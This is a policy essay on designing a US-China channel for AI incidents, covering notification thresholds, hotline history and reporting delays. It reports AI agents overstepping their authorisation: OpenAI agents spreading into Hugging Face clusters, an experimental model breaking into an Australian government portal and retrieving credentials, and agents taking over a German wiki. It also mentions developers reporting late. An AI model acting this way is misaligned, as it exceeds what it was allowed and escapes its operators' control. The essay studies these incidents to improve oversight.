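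The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), which governs calls on the link, says the caller should normally give 48 hours' notice, but in a crisis either side may ask for a call with none. The other side should then reply in writing within 24 hours, and it may offer a substitute if the person requested is unavailable. The parties should preferably hold the call within 48 hours of the first request. Karson and Koh give the 48-hour rule without the crisis exception, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes a similar rule and also omits the exception.

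The line's weaknesses in an emergency are the day allowed for a reply and the freedom to refuse, not the notice rule. The mechanism is voluntary, and Wei seems to have broken none of its terms in 2023. A day is also a long time in an AI incident. In July, OpenAI's agents spread through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters in a single weekend.

The link between the US and Chinese militaries was dormant in 2022 and 2023, but Beijing never formally suspended it, as Karson and Koh note. Beijing cancelled the military dialogues around the link in protest at Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In calmer periods, the two militaries regularly use the link for routine business, according to Pacific Forum.

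The balloon incident is the closest of these episodes to an AI accident. One country's machine entered another's territory, and Beijing maintained that it was a civilian airship blown off course. Washington shot it down and then telephoned. The Chinese Defence Ministry refused the call, saying Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue, Setopati reported. A government that disables another country's runaway agents before calling should expect a similar refusal.

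### Why Beijing doesn't answer

Freeman and McFarland take their title from a Chinese objection to crisis lines, that they are seatbelts for speeders. American ships and reconnaissance aircraft operate close to the Chinese coast, and Beijing wants them to stop. A line that helps calm tensions after a collision makes those operations less risky for Washington, which might then order more of them. In 2021 a Chinese Defence Ministry spokesman, Tan Kefei, said Washington "should not claim that it wants to set up a hotline" while increasing its military presence in the region, the Carnegie Endowment (2021) reported. The same objection applies to AI, because a channel for explaining accidents would make it less risky for Washington to let its laboratories run dangerous tests.

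A state can also apply pressure by not answering. Wang Xue of Nanjing University, quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, writes that China refuses and delays calls to show resolve. Freeman and McFarland add that Chinese strategists see a crisis partly as a chance to gain leverage, which a quick, reassuring conversation would waste.

A more mundane explanation should most worry the designer of a technical channel. Freeman and McFarland describe a system in which nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. A junior official who spoke sooner could face charges of foreign influence. Even the defence minister may have little to offer, because as of 2024 he did not sit on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. A Chinese engineer who had found the server behind an attack might, like the ministry staff of 2001,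 lack permission to share what they knew.

The Jamestown analysis interprets the same record more hopefully, concluding that Beijing answers when it fears escalation and that an unanswered call means it does not. This fits the contrast between 2020, when Chinese commanders thought an American attack might be coming, and 2023, when they had no such fear. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy scholar, told the Institute for Security and Technology (2024) that Beijing typically favours private, direct, bilateral contact when it is genuinely worried. If so, an AI channel might well work in the worst incidents but fail in moderate ones, which can get worse while nobody is talking. The damaged American aircraft of 2001 had already landed when the ambassador began telephoning, but AI agents that nobody has stopped will keep acting while calls go unanswered.

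The six episodes are not a fair sample. Ruhl (2024) points out in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* that most crisis communications are classified and that nobody can know how past crises would have gone without the hotline. Refused calls get into the newspapers because one side wants to complain, while both sides may prefer to keep successful calls quiet. Beijing also saw itself as the injured party in most of the known failures. There is no public case in which Beijing needed to explain an accident of its own and Washington did not answer.

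### Would a narrow, routine, civilian channel survive?

Karson and Koh accept that politics has repeatedly disrupted the existing lines and propose a more modest channel. Civilian agencies would run it, and it would carry only technical facts about incidents, leaving accusations against the other state to other bodies. It would be voluntary, and regular exchanges would keep it in use between emergencies. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, similarly argue that US-China dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them.

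The Incidents at Sea reviews support them, and so do the hotlines on China's disputed border with India. According to the Jamestown Foundation, there are at least six of these hotlines, and battalion and brigade commanders use them to talk immediately when a minor clash starts. Chinese officers well below the leadership can therefore speak to a rival's officers at once if the matter is local and their superiors have approved the arrangement beforehand. I expect the same would apply to engineers.

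Other cases count against the proposal, starting with the channel that Godek and Elmgren recommend as a model. The American and Chinese defence ministries signed the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), usually known as the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, to give their officers a regular forum on safety at sea and in the air. Its meetings are narrow and routine, but Beijing still cancelled them after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. VOV World reported that the officers met in December 2021 and then not again until April 2024, in Honolulu. They met again in Shanghai in April 2025, according to The Watch.

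Military channels may be especially vulnerable, as Karson and Koh say, but Beijing has cut off civilian ones too. In August 2022 it also suspended cooperation with Washington on climate change, illegal drugs and cross-border crime. In 2014 it had pulled out of a joint working group on cybersecurity after American prosecutors indicted hackers with alleged links to the Chinese military. The 2014 case is the more troubling precedent because the dispute was about the subject the group had been set up to discuss. If American prosecutors charged a Chinese laboratory over a runaway agent, in a Chinese equivalent of California's lawsuit against OpenAI, Beijing could withdraw from the AI channel just when both sides needed it.

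Lines between lower-ranking officials can also fail. In 2023, as relations deteriorated, Chinese officials left Philippine calls unanswered on the line between the two countries' navies and coast guards. North and South Korea have closed their line for both short and long periods, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The South Korea-Japan-United States Trilateral Hotline*.

The reply to the sceptics is about half right. Routine use trains the staff and gives both governments something to lose. But scheduled meetings are easy to cancel, and Beijing has cancelled them precisely because Washington values them. Karson and Koh concede that no US-China channel is immune to political shocks. They put more weight on both governments seeing roughly the same danger. A shared danger probably kept the American and Soviet navies talking, because either side could lose a ship in a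 collision.

The two governments could reduce some of this risk by agreeing in advance to keep the duty desks running if the AI dialogue is cancelled, so that an angry minister could call off a meeting without stopping the notices. A written line would also help. Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's suggestion that such a line should let the recipient acknowledge a message without issuing a formal reply. A duty officer in Beijing could then confirm receipt within minutes while superiors decided what to say. There should also be a second route. In 2020, retired officials and scholars in unofficial talks helped convey Beijing's fears to the Pentagon before Milley made his call.

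The United States needs some of the same protection against its own decisions. Its navy almost skipped the 1980 review, and the Geneva talks on AI lapsed largely because of how the American side had staffed them.

### When an incident must change channels

The table compares political and technical channels. No technical channel for AI incidents has a public record yet, so the technical entries describe how one would have to work.

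| | Political channel | Technical channel |
|---|---|---|
| User | Leaders, ministers, diplomats, commanders | Incident responders, AI specialists and the duty officers who connect them |
| Message | Intentions, decisions, warnings, requests for restraint | Times, affected systems, ways to recognise the agents, steps taken to stop them |
| Speed | Minutes to transmit; hours or days to agree on a reply | Minutes to acknowledge; hours or days to establish the facts |
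| Authority | Can commit the government and order or halt a military response | Can share facts cleared for release and carry out agreed steps |
| Typical failure | One side refuses the call to show displeasure, or uses the line to threaten | Nobody has the facts, or nobody has permission to send them; a political quarrel closes the channel |

Most incidents should start with the specialists, because at first neither government knows enough for its leaders to say anything useful. Karson and Koh would keep clearly hostile, state-directed incidents out of the technical channel altogether. That is sensible once somebody knows that an incident is hostile, but the victim of an intrusion can seldom tell at the start. It is safer to let any incident in and to agree on what sends it upwards:

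- Either government is considering retaliation or has raised its military alert.
- The agents have reached military command systems, anything connected with nuclear weapons, or a service on which lives depend.
- The next step needs a decision that the specialists cannot make, such as disconnecting a data centre.
- The evidence suggests that a state ordered the operation, or the two sides' specialists cannot agree on whether one did.
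- The agreed time for an acknowledgement has passed without one.

The specialists should keep talking after the leaders take over, much as the embassies worked alongside the hotline on the day of the Liberty attack.

Leaders who receive a question over a crisis line also have to pass it down to people who can check the facts, and then send the answer back. In June 1967 Johnson complained over the hotline about Soviet press reports that American aircraft were fighting on Israel's side. Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether they had seen this. They had not, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. But Kosygin never told Johnson what the ships had reported, so Johnson raised the matter again the next day, and American diplomats worked hard to rebut a charge that Moscow had already checked and found false.

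## Deciding which incidents require a notice

The September texts promise a channel for AI incidents but do not define "incident". A notification threshold is the agreed test for when a government must send a notice. States already use such tests for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, and researchers have measured how well the disease test works.

### The nuclear accident rule

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell other countries. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear power station found contamination that had not come from their plant, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. Five months after the explosion, states adopted the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

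A government owes a notice under the Convention when all of these conditions hold:

- An accident involves a facility or activity of the state, or of a person or company under its jurisdiction or control. The list of facilities and activities runs from reactors and waste sites to power sources in space objects.
- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape.
- The material has crossed a border or may cross one, and could matter for safety in another state.

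The government must then "forthwith" notify the states that are or may be physically affected, and tell them what happened, when and where. It can do so directly or through the IAEA, which it must also inform. It can choose whether to report other nuclear accidents.

Much of this would carry over to AI. The words "likely" and "may" mean that a government can't wait until damage occurs to warn anyone. A private company's accident counts as much as a state's. The duty to warn other states covers only those that might be affected, so a government doesn't have to report every accident to a rival.

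The Convention lets the government that had the accident decide whether it meets the test for notification, and it requires notice "forthwith" without specifying a number of hours. Neighbouring states can partly make up for these weaknesses by measuring radiation themselves. An AI agent seldom leaves such a clear trace of its origin, so a government would have a better chance of hiding an AI accident than the Soviet government had of hiding Chernobyl in 1986.

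China signed the Convention on the day of its adoption. In a declaration published by the IAEA, it cited the urgency of nuclear safety and agreed to apply the rules before they entered into force for China, but refused to be bound by the procedures for settling disputes. China has therefore already accepted a duty to notify, as long as no outside judge could rule on whether it had complied. It would probably also refuse to be bound by an arbitration clause in an AI agreement.

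### The disease rule and its four questions

The World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote its International Health Regulations after the SARS outbreak of 2003. The new rules cover any dangerous event, including a disease nobody has seen before. As Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, explain, officials ask four questions:

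- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a major risk of international spread?
- Is there a major risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO. Officials skip the questions for smallpox, SARS, wild-type polio and new subtypes of human influenza, because a single case of any of these always requires a notice.

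The 24-hour deadline starts only once officials have assessed the event, so a government can assess slowly without missing it. In WHO's compilation of proposed amendments (2023), the United States, India and New Zealand proposed that officials finish the assessment within 48 hours of the national contact office receiving the information. Russia and Malaysia proposed much the same. The amendments adopted in 2024, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), leave that limit out of the notification article, though they say elsewhere that states should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. American negotiators have already argued for the kind of deadline an AI channel needs, one that starts when the information arrives.

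Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012), in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, surveyed 133 of the national offices that send these notices. Of these, 89 per cent called the 24-hour deadline reasonable, but 40 per cent needed clearance from two or three people or offices before sending a notice. Nearly a third worried that contacting a neighbouring country's office early might alarm its government unnecessarily. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* sensibly allows the British office to discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO before a laboratory has confirmed it.

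Edelstein and colleagues tested the four questions by having an investigator apply them to 175 past disease events, using only what was known at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, which events had been of international concern. The questions flagged 44 of the 46 the experts had picked, but also 80 of the other 129.

Reliability varied between questions. The investigator and the experts agreed on whether an event was serious only 50 per cent of the time, on whether it was unusual 58 per cent of the time, on international spread 81 per cent, and on travel and trade restrictions 96 per cent. The investigator applied the rules more rigidly than a real official would, so the false alarms may be overstated. Still, the result suggests building an AI test around facts, such as whether an agent has entered a computer abroad, and relying less on the word "serious".

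### Severity scales and the OECD's definitions

Nuclear regulators also rate events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which has seven levels. Each level is about ten times as severe as the one below, according to the IAEA. The rating is based on harm to people and the environment, failed barriers, and weakened layers of backup protection ("defence in depth"), so an event that hurt nobody can still receive a rating. The IAEA encourages states to share information on events at Level 2 and above, and on any that attract international public interest.

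The scale doesn't trigger the notice, however. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not require plant operators to use it for their notifications, and regulators settle the final rating later. An AI channel should also keep notification separate from severity rating. If officials had to agree on a severity level before sending a notice, they could spend the first day arguing about the level.

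The most widely discussed vocabulary for AI comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries to which China does not belong. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, call an event an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

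- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident. Hazards include near misses. Both terms also have "serious" versions, and a "disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

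The distinction between incident and hazard is useful, but neither definition would work as a threshold for an emergency line. Training a model on copyrighted text could count as an incident, and the definition doesn't require the harm to cross a border. The "serious" version may be too strict about infrastructure, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. An agent that shut down a power grid for a day might not qualify on that ground, although the affected government would want an explanation.

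### Three proposed tests and four cases from 2026

Karson and Koh, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines.

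Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as the hospital shutdown in his hypothetical example. These were comments to a reporter rather than draft rules, but taken literally, Triolo's test, Chan's test and the IAPS definition would each cover a different set of incidents.

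| Case from 2026 | IAPS: danger requiring a large-scale response | Triolo: unauthorised access in either country | Chan: serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably not; the companies contained it themselves | Yes | No publicly known harm on that scale |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian health-statistics portal | No public sign of such danger | No; the portal was in neither country | No publicly known harm on that scale |
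| Russian-speaking hackers' agents attack French websites | Misuse counts, but there is no public sign of such danger | No; the sites were French | No publicly known harm on that scale |
| A chatbot's false report nearly leads US forces to board a Chinese ship | Arguable; lives were at risk, but an internal check was enough | No; no agent broke in anywhere | No; officials stopped the operation in time |

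Of the three tests, only Triolo's clearly calls for a notice in any of the four cases. Under that test, Washington would tell Beijing that an American company's agents had broken into another American company. All three tests would cover Chan's hypothetical hospital if it were in the United States or China. They differ on incidents in which an agent gets into a system but does little visible damage, and most publicly known incidents so far are of this kind.

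The tests are all based on access or harm, as a safety regulator's might be, and none covers the risk that the other government might mistake the incident for an attack. An agent that quietly copied files from a Chinese ministry would hurt nobody and need no large-scale response, but it would look like American espionage. A threshold that excluded such an incident would defeat the main purpose of the channel, which is to prevent that kind of mistake.

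*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy proposal, uses numerical thresholds instead of the word "serious". Governments would report any incident that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses of more than $200,000, or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. Numerical thresholds prevent some arguments, but officials seldom know the losses in the first two days. The 48-hour deadline also runs from the incident itself, so in July it would have expired a week before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own.

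### How many notices a year?

Nobody knows how many cross-border AI incidents to expect, so the following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose American and Chinese officials learn of 200 events a year in which an AI agent from one country does something unauthorised that affects the other. Suppose also that 20 of these are important, meaning the other government would, with hindsight, have wanted a warning.

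We assume that the low threshold performs as well as the disease rule did in the study by Edelstein and colleagues, catching 96 per cent of the important events and flagging 62 per cent of the rest. The high threshold requires visible, serious harm. We assume that it catches 40 per cent of the important events, because harm often appears late or not at all, and flags 2 per cent of the rest.

| Result per year | Low threshold | High threshold |
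|---|---|---|
| Notices about important events | 19 | 8 |
| Notices about other events | 112 | 4 |
| Total notices | 131 | 12 |
| Important events missed | 1 | 12 |

The low threshold produces a notice roughly every three days, and about one in seven is important. The important event it misses would probably have looked trivial at the start. The high threshold produces one notice a month, usually about something important, but it misses more than half of the important events. The missed events would include quiet intrusions into government systems, which cause no visible harm until somebody finds them and suspects espionage.

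Edelstein and colleagues prefer the low threshold for disease because a missed epidemic does far more harm than a false alarm. They add that false alarms are tolerable only while the total stays small. If there were 2,000 AI events a year and the proportions stayed the same, the low threshold would produce between three and four notices a day, and duty officers would soon stop reading them carefully.

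A low threshold has another drawback between rivals, because each notice reveals something about what a country's laboratories can do and where their controls fail. Officials who already hesitate to alarm a friendly neighbour about influenza would hesitate more to notify a rival of an AI incident. They might quietly apply a higher threshold than the agreed one.

Two levels of reporting would help. Urgent notices would go out under a fairly strict test, and the two sides would exchange a monthly summary of lesser events with the sensitive details removed. Similarly, under the health rules, a state "should" keep WHO informed about events that fall short of the threshold or that it can't yet assess. Before the 2024 amendments, the wording was "may". A monthly summary would also give the channel the routine use that its supporters want.

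### A draft test

The following wording for urgent notices borrows the Convention's concern with what is likely and the health rules' combination of automatic cases and questions.

A government sends a notice within 24 hours of its contact office receiving credible information that an AI system run from its territory is acting, or has acted, outside what its developer or operator authorised, if either of these is true:

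- The system has entered, or is likely to enter, a computer belonging to the other country's government, armed forces or essential services, such as hospitals, banks, power and water.
- At least two of the following apply: the system has entered some other computer in that country; nobody has managed to stop it; it has caused serious harm there or is likely to; the other government could mistake its activity for a deliberate attack.

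The 24-hour limit runs from when the information arrives, so a slow assessment does not extend it. An official who is still unsure after 24 hours sends the notice anyway and marks it as preliminary. The question of whether an accident could be mistaken for an attack is as subjective as the health rules' question about seriousness, so it cannot trigger a notice on its own.

If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese software company in July, the test would have required a notice. The agents would have entered a computer in China, and Hugging Face's reaction shows that the company could easily have suspected an attack. The real incident would not have required a notice, because there is no public evidence that it reached a computer in China.

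A government can apply a notice threshold only to incidents it knows about. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Most near misses belong in the monthly summary. The agents that tried and failed to enter American and Canadian government websites did no known damage, and Epoch AI found that a single episode can involve tens of thousands of requests. An attempt still under way against a military network requires a notice, because the agents may still succeed and the defenders may already be preparing a response. The draft covers such attempts with the words "likely to enter".

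It is harder to decide whether a test that goes wrong inside a company requires a notice. OpenAI's agents were causing trouble inside the company days before they broke into Hugging Face. An early warning would have been valuable, but neither government is likely to tell its main rival each time an agent misbehaves in a laboratory. Under the draft, no notice is due while the agents remain on the company's own network and have no obvious way out. A notice becomes due if they reach the open internet and start targeting a list of Chinese hospitals. This rule would miss some early warnings, but both governments would probably reject a broader one.

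Stolen model weights need their own clause. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. Stolen weights do nothing until somebody uses them, so neither Triolo's test nor Chan's clearly covers the theft. Karson and Koh include theft when the thieves are non-state actors and the model is spreading out of control.

If a model's weights are stolen, Washington may not know who took them and may suspect Beijing, which would make it reluctant to describe what it had lost. A workable rule would require a notice once the weights are circulating publicly, or once there is good evidence that a criminal or terrorist group has them. After the May summit, Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, so the two governments may find this rule easier to agree on than most.

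Publishing an open-weight model is a business decision and shouldn't require a notice, however capable the model is. It is harder to decide who should send the notice when someone loses control of an agent running on such a model. Under Bessent's formula, each government warns about its own models, so if a company in Texas lost control of an agent built on a Chinese open-weight model, Beijing would have to report an event it knew nothing about. The draft follows the nuclear Convention and gives the duty to the government with jurisdiction over the operator. China could still help by explaining how the model works.

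Notice of an incident in a third country should normally go to that country. When an OpenAI agent entered the Australian portal, there was no need to warn China as well as Australia. The United States and China should use their channel if agents reach an American or Chinese embassy, military base or government network abroad. The draft's reference to government and armed forces would cover these cases. They should also use it if agents pass through a third country's servers on their way to China or the United States. In that case the third country needs its own notice, because its police may be the only people who can lawfully seize the servers.

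### What "loss of control" means in Washington and Beijing

The draft avoids the phrase "loss of control" because the two sides use it differently, and neither uses it consistently.

Americans apply the phrase "loss of control" to events of very different sizes. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the Hugging Face attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. The Center for American Progress, which quotes her, also uses the phrase for a future in which AI systems exceed people's ability to understand and control them. Someone who hears only the second meaning may dismiss the subject as speculation, much as the Chinese delegation did in Geneva.

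Chinese leaders increasingly discuss loss of control of AI as a matter of emergency management. Xi has called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and recently singled out "technological loss of control" (*jishu shikong*), according to Karson and Koh. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. People also use *shikong* to describe a skidding car or a crowd that the police can't contain, and the word doesn't specify who has lost control of what. The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party would fear a rogue AI mainly because nationwide chaos could threaten the party's rule.

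If that reading is right, the two governments could classify the same incident differently. If an AI agent escaped a test environment but did no harm, American engineers would call it a loss of control, while a Chinese emergency official might see no emergency. If an AI system followed criminals' instructions and spread panic through a city, the Chinese official might say the situation was out of control, while the Americans would call it misuse. This is an inference from a few public statements, and Chinese usage varies considerably. Negotiators can avoid the problem by describing what the system did, whether anyone had authorised that action and whether anyone could stop the system.

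### Separating a security threat from competition

Shortly before the September talks, a post from the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) set out two principles for discussing AI with Washington, which many observers took to be Beijing's conditions. The first was to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The second was that the United States should prove that any rules bind its own companies before asking China to restrict its models.

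Beijing has some reason to worry that Washington will present commercial complaints as safety problems. White House officials have accused Chinese companies of improper distillation, or training a model on the answers of a competitor's more advanced one. In September, Washington issued a cybersecurity warning about distillation. If a notice could cover it, trade disputes would soon fill the channel, and Beijing could respond with complaints about chip controls.

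A notification threshold can meet most of this demand while giving up little. It should depend on what an AI system has done to somebody else's computers, not on how capable the system is or whose market share it threatens. The two governments could also specify that model releases, distillation, chip purchases and breaches of export controls do not require a notice. The draft would apply equally to both countries' companies, which partly meets CCTV's other principle, but it wouldn't provide the third-party audits of American companies that the post also demanded.

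The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to adopt the Chinese phrase and define a "genuine security threat" narrowly, with room to expand the definition later. Under its proposal, a threat that met the definition would require steps to slow the development of advanced AI. Using the same definition for notices would be a mistake, because a government that reported an accident would strengthen the case for restricting its own laboratories, and so would have a strong reason to keep quiet. The threshold for notifying a rival should be much lower than the threshold for slowing down an industry, and the two governments should negotiate them separately.

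## Getting the facts from the developer to the government's contact point

A 24-hour deadline that starts when a contact office learns of an incident has no effect until somebody tells the office. The developer first has to detect the event, confirm what happened and report it to its own government. Officials then have to assess the report, and somebody with the authority has to notify the other government. The best public record of how long this can take comes from Australia, whose government has tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about a single breach.

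### The Medicare breach, day by day

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental model, not intended for release, a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. After having trouble finding the figures, the model discovered a way into the non-public part of a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance scheme. According to the company's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands, wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no sign that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

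The model entered the portal on June 18, when it was early morning on June 19 in Australia. The table uses the Australian dates from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which sets out the tabled documents in order.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers the breach | June 19 to August 12 at the latest | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | August 12 or earlier to September 10 | At least 29 |
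| Services Australia reads the email | September 10 to 11 | 1 |
| Its staff confirm the security flaw | September 11 to 15 | 4 |
| The prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety officials learn of it | September 15 to 19 | 4 |
| Total | June 19 to September 19 | 92 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days. It found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to go back through billions of earlier training and test runs. It then took at least another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. During those weeks, on September 1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays a Guardian Australia report. (Altman may not have known about it.)

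Anyone designing a contact point can learn more from the Australian government's nine days. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 on a Thursday morning, in an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Services Australia had a 24-hour cyber operations centre, but the email didn't go there. Staff read it 35 hours later, on Friday afternoon, and began to validate it on Monday. On Tuesday they confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency) and took the portal offline.

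Services Australia had marked the incident "low" in impact, and its security chief planned to brief the minister's office at a regular catch-up. The rating was a reasonable judgement of the damage, but it did not reflect the political importance of a foreign company's AI breaking into a government system. The matter reached the prime minister's office only after the minister asked for an urgent meeting. A contact point that relied on such ratings would hear late about quiet intrusions that could look like espionage.

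OpenAI's first message was inaccurate despite its long investigation. The September 10 email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister repeated this on September 18. Ten days later, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

### What OpenAI admitted in October

At an Australian parliamentary committee hearing on October 6, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and said the company should have told the affected organisations much sooner. He said it had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but had since learned that it was better "to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that Kwon accepted that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

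The committee asked why nobody had called a minister. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon answered that staff had seen "a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. They were right to contact specialists, but they had no agreed address for them and sent nothing to the political side. A government desk for AI incidents would have given them one place to write to, and its staff could have informed both the specialists and the political side.

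Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He said this had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales state government about another hack within 48 hours. If the same monitoring had worked in June, most of the 83-day delay would have been avoided. However, the 48-hour figure is the company's own and comes from a single case.

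### Incidents that never leave the company

A developer can also decide that an event does not need to be reported. In the spring of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed this in September, only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the activity because it did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported.

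Late reporting is not limited to OpenAI or to American companies. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

On September 16 OpenAI published a voluntary disclosure policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag an incident for review. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes a slower track, with no timetable, for complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may need to notify someone outside the company. A case in which an agent broke into a foreign ministry would almost certainly go on this track. Kwon's later promise to notify first and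 investigate afterwards would remove the delay if OpenAI keeps it, but no law requires the company to do so.

### Reporting duties and deadlines

In July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim (2025) in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California and New York have since passed their own laws. China also has rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, whether or not they involve AI.

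| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | Large developers, to a new office in the state Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
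| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" under the Act; under the voluntary code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures, in force since November 2025 | Network operators, to regulators and, for critical infrastructure, the police | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 hours for central government bodies, 4 hours for other operators |

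China's 2025 national emergency plan is a framework for dividing up officials' work. It does not set a reporting deadline specific to AI.

The deadlines look tight, especially the Chinese ones, but probably none of these rules would have required a report on a case like the Medicare breach. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. It counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. An agent looking for statistics on skin medicines would probably meet neither condition.

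The EU code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches comes closest. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release this one. (The Act's Article 73 will require similar reports on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, once the rules for those systems apply.)

The Chinese measures require the operator of a damaged network to report, so a Chinese hospital would have to tell the authorities about an intrusion within hours. A Chinese laboratory whose agents had entered an American hospital's network might not have to report anything, because its own network would be unharmed. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do require companies to report to the government, but Wei and Heim describe that duty as covering illegal content.

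Even a report that the law requires may not reach the people who would have to warn the Chinese government. Under SB 53, the report goes to California's state government, which may pass it on to the federal government but doesn't have to. In September, OpenAI was still working on possible ways to report incidents to the federal government, according to The Indian Express.

### The fastest and slowest lawful routes

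The time limits in the rules and in the previous section's draft test can be added together, assuming each company uses all the time the law allows, state officials forward the report to Washington at once, and the contact office takes the full 24 hours allowed by the draft test before notifying the other country.

- From California, with lives at risk: 24 hours plus 24 hours, or two days after discovery.
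- From New York: 72 hours plus 24 hours, or four days after the developer has determined that there was an incident.
- From California, with no immediate danger: 15 days plus one day, or 16 days after discovery.
- From an ordinary Chinese network operator: four hours to the provincial regulator, one more hour to the national one if the incident is major, then 24 hours, or 29 hours in all.
- From Chinese critical infrastructure: one hour, then half an hour if the incident is major, then 24 hours, or 25 and a half hours in all.

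Companies and governments may also report sooner than the time limits require. A laboratory could call the US government within minutes of an alarm, and these rules do not prevent a notice to the Chinese government within the same hour.

The law sets no maximum for the total time, because all these periods start only when somebody discovers the incident. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, and a delay that long would lengthen the 16-day route from California to 70 days. If the incident falls outside every legal definition, the company need never report it, and a notice may never be sent. Shorter reporting deadlines would therefore help less than better monitoring inside the laboratories and a legal definition that covers unauthorised entry into other people's computers.

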